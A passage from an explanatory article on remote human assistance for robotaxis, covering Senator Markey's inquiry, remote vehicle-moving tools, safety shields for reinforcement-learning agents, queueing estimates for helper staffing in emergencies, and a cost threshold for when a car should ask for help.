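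*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, objects that this assumes a car can get off the road without guidance, when it may need guidance to do so. A few companies let staff move a car remotely, within limits, in such cases. Tesla says in its letter that its staff can take over a stationary car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo had a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

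Software can also choose the fallback one action at a time. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it. The shield allows the action if every possible result leaves the agent in a state from which it can stay safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe action. An agent that starts in a safe state then never breaks the safety rules, provided the shield's model of the possible results is correct.

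Shields can also leave a robot stuck, or make it waver at the edge of the safe area. To reduce this, Jin and colleagues' method checks several steps ahead and simulates the safe actions to find which leads to the best result. They have tested it only in small grid worlds.

A company can avoid some of these decisions by narrowing the operational design domain, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off roads likely to flood. Zoox monitors how busy its remote helpers are and may offer fewer robotaxis when they are overloaded.

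### How many helpers a shared emergency needs

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour, at random times, and each answer takes a helper one minute. That is about 17 requests a minute. With 20 helpers, the average wait would be about six seconds, according to a standard queueing formula.

Now suppose a power cut means all 1,000 vehicles need help within five minutes. The total work is still 1,000 minutes, but keeping up takes 200 helpers. With only 20, the queue reaches 900 vehicles after five minutes. Vehicles wait about 22 minutes on average, and the last one waits 45. If the company kept 200 helpers on duty all the time, they would be busy for only about 8% of an ordinary hour.

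Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If 1,000 of those vehicles asked for help within five minutes, and each answer took one minute, 70 workers would need about 14 minutes to answer them all. If each vehicle asked again at four more intersections, they would need over an hour. These estimates are optimistic, because Waymo reserves some tasks for specially trained staff.

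In ordinary conditions the system seems to have plenty of spare capacity. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, people answer the car's requests within seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of them before a person replies. If the car can withdraw a request once it has resolved it, people have fewer to answer than the cars send.

Markey's office pays particular attention to latency, the time a signal takes to travel, which averages between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds across the companies that gave figures. Latency matters a great deal for steering a car remotely, but a queue of several minutes is a much bigger problem when a stationary car needs guidance.

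### The cost of asking too often

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often people help their vehicles. Waymo called the rate a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not material to judging its software. Waymo is partly right, since a low rate could mean that the cars are competent or overconfident. Koopman warns in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that tracking the rate can harm safety if a company presses its engineers to reduce it. But outsiders can't judge whether 70 workers are enough without knowing the rate, especially the rate in an emergency.

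Asking for help can also lead to mistakes when the helper is wrong, as in the case of the Austin school bus. The companies say their vehicles reject unsafe advice. A car can do this when its sensors show a cyclist blocking the suggested path. It has far less basis for rejecting an answer when it asked the question because it could not settle the matter itself.

Let p be the chance that the car is wrong if it decides alone, h the chance that the helper is wrong, c the cost of asking and L the harm from a wrong decision. Asking is worthwhile if

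p > h + c/L

Suppose the helper is wrong 1% of the time and asking takes one minute. If a mistake is as bad as ten minutes' delay, the car should ask only when its chance of error is above 11%. If a mistake is as bad as 1,000 minutes' delay, the threshold falls to 1.1%. In the emergency with 20 helpers, asking takes about 23 minutes, which raises the 1.1% threshold to 3.3%. A car that kept its everyday threshold would ask too often, and each extra question would lengthen the wait for the cars behind it in the queue.
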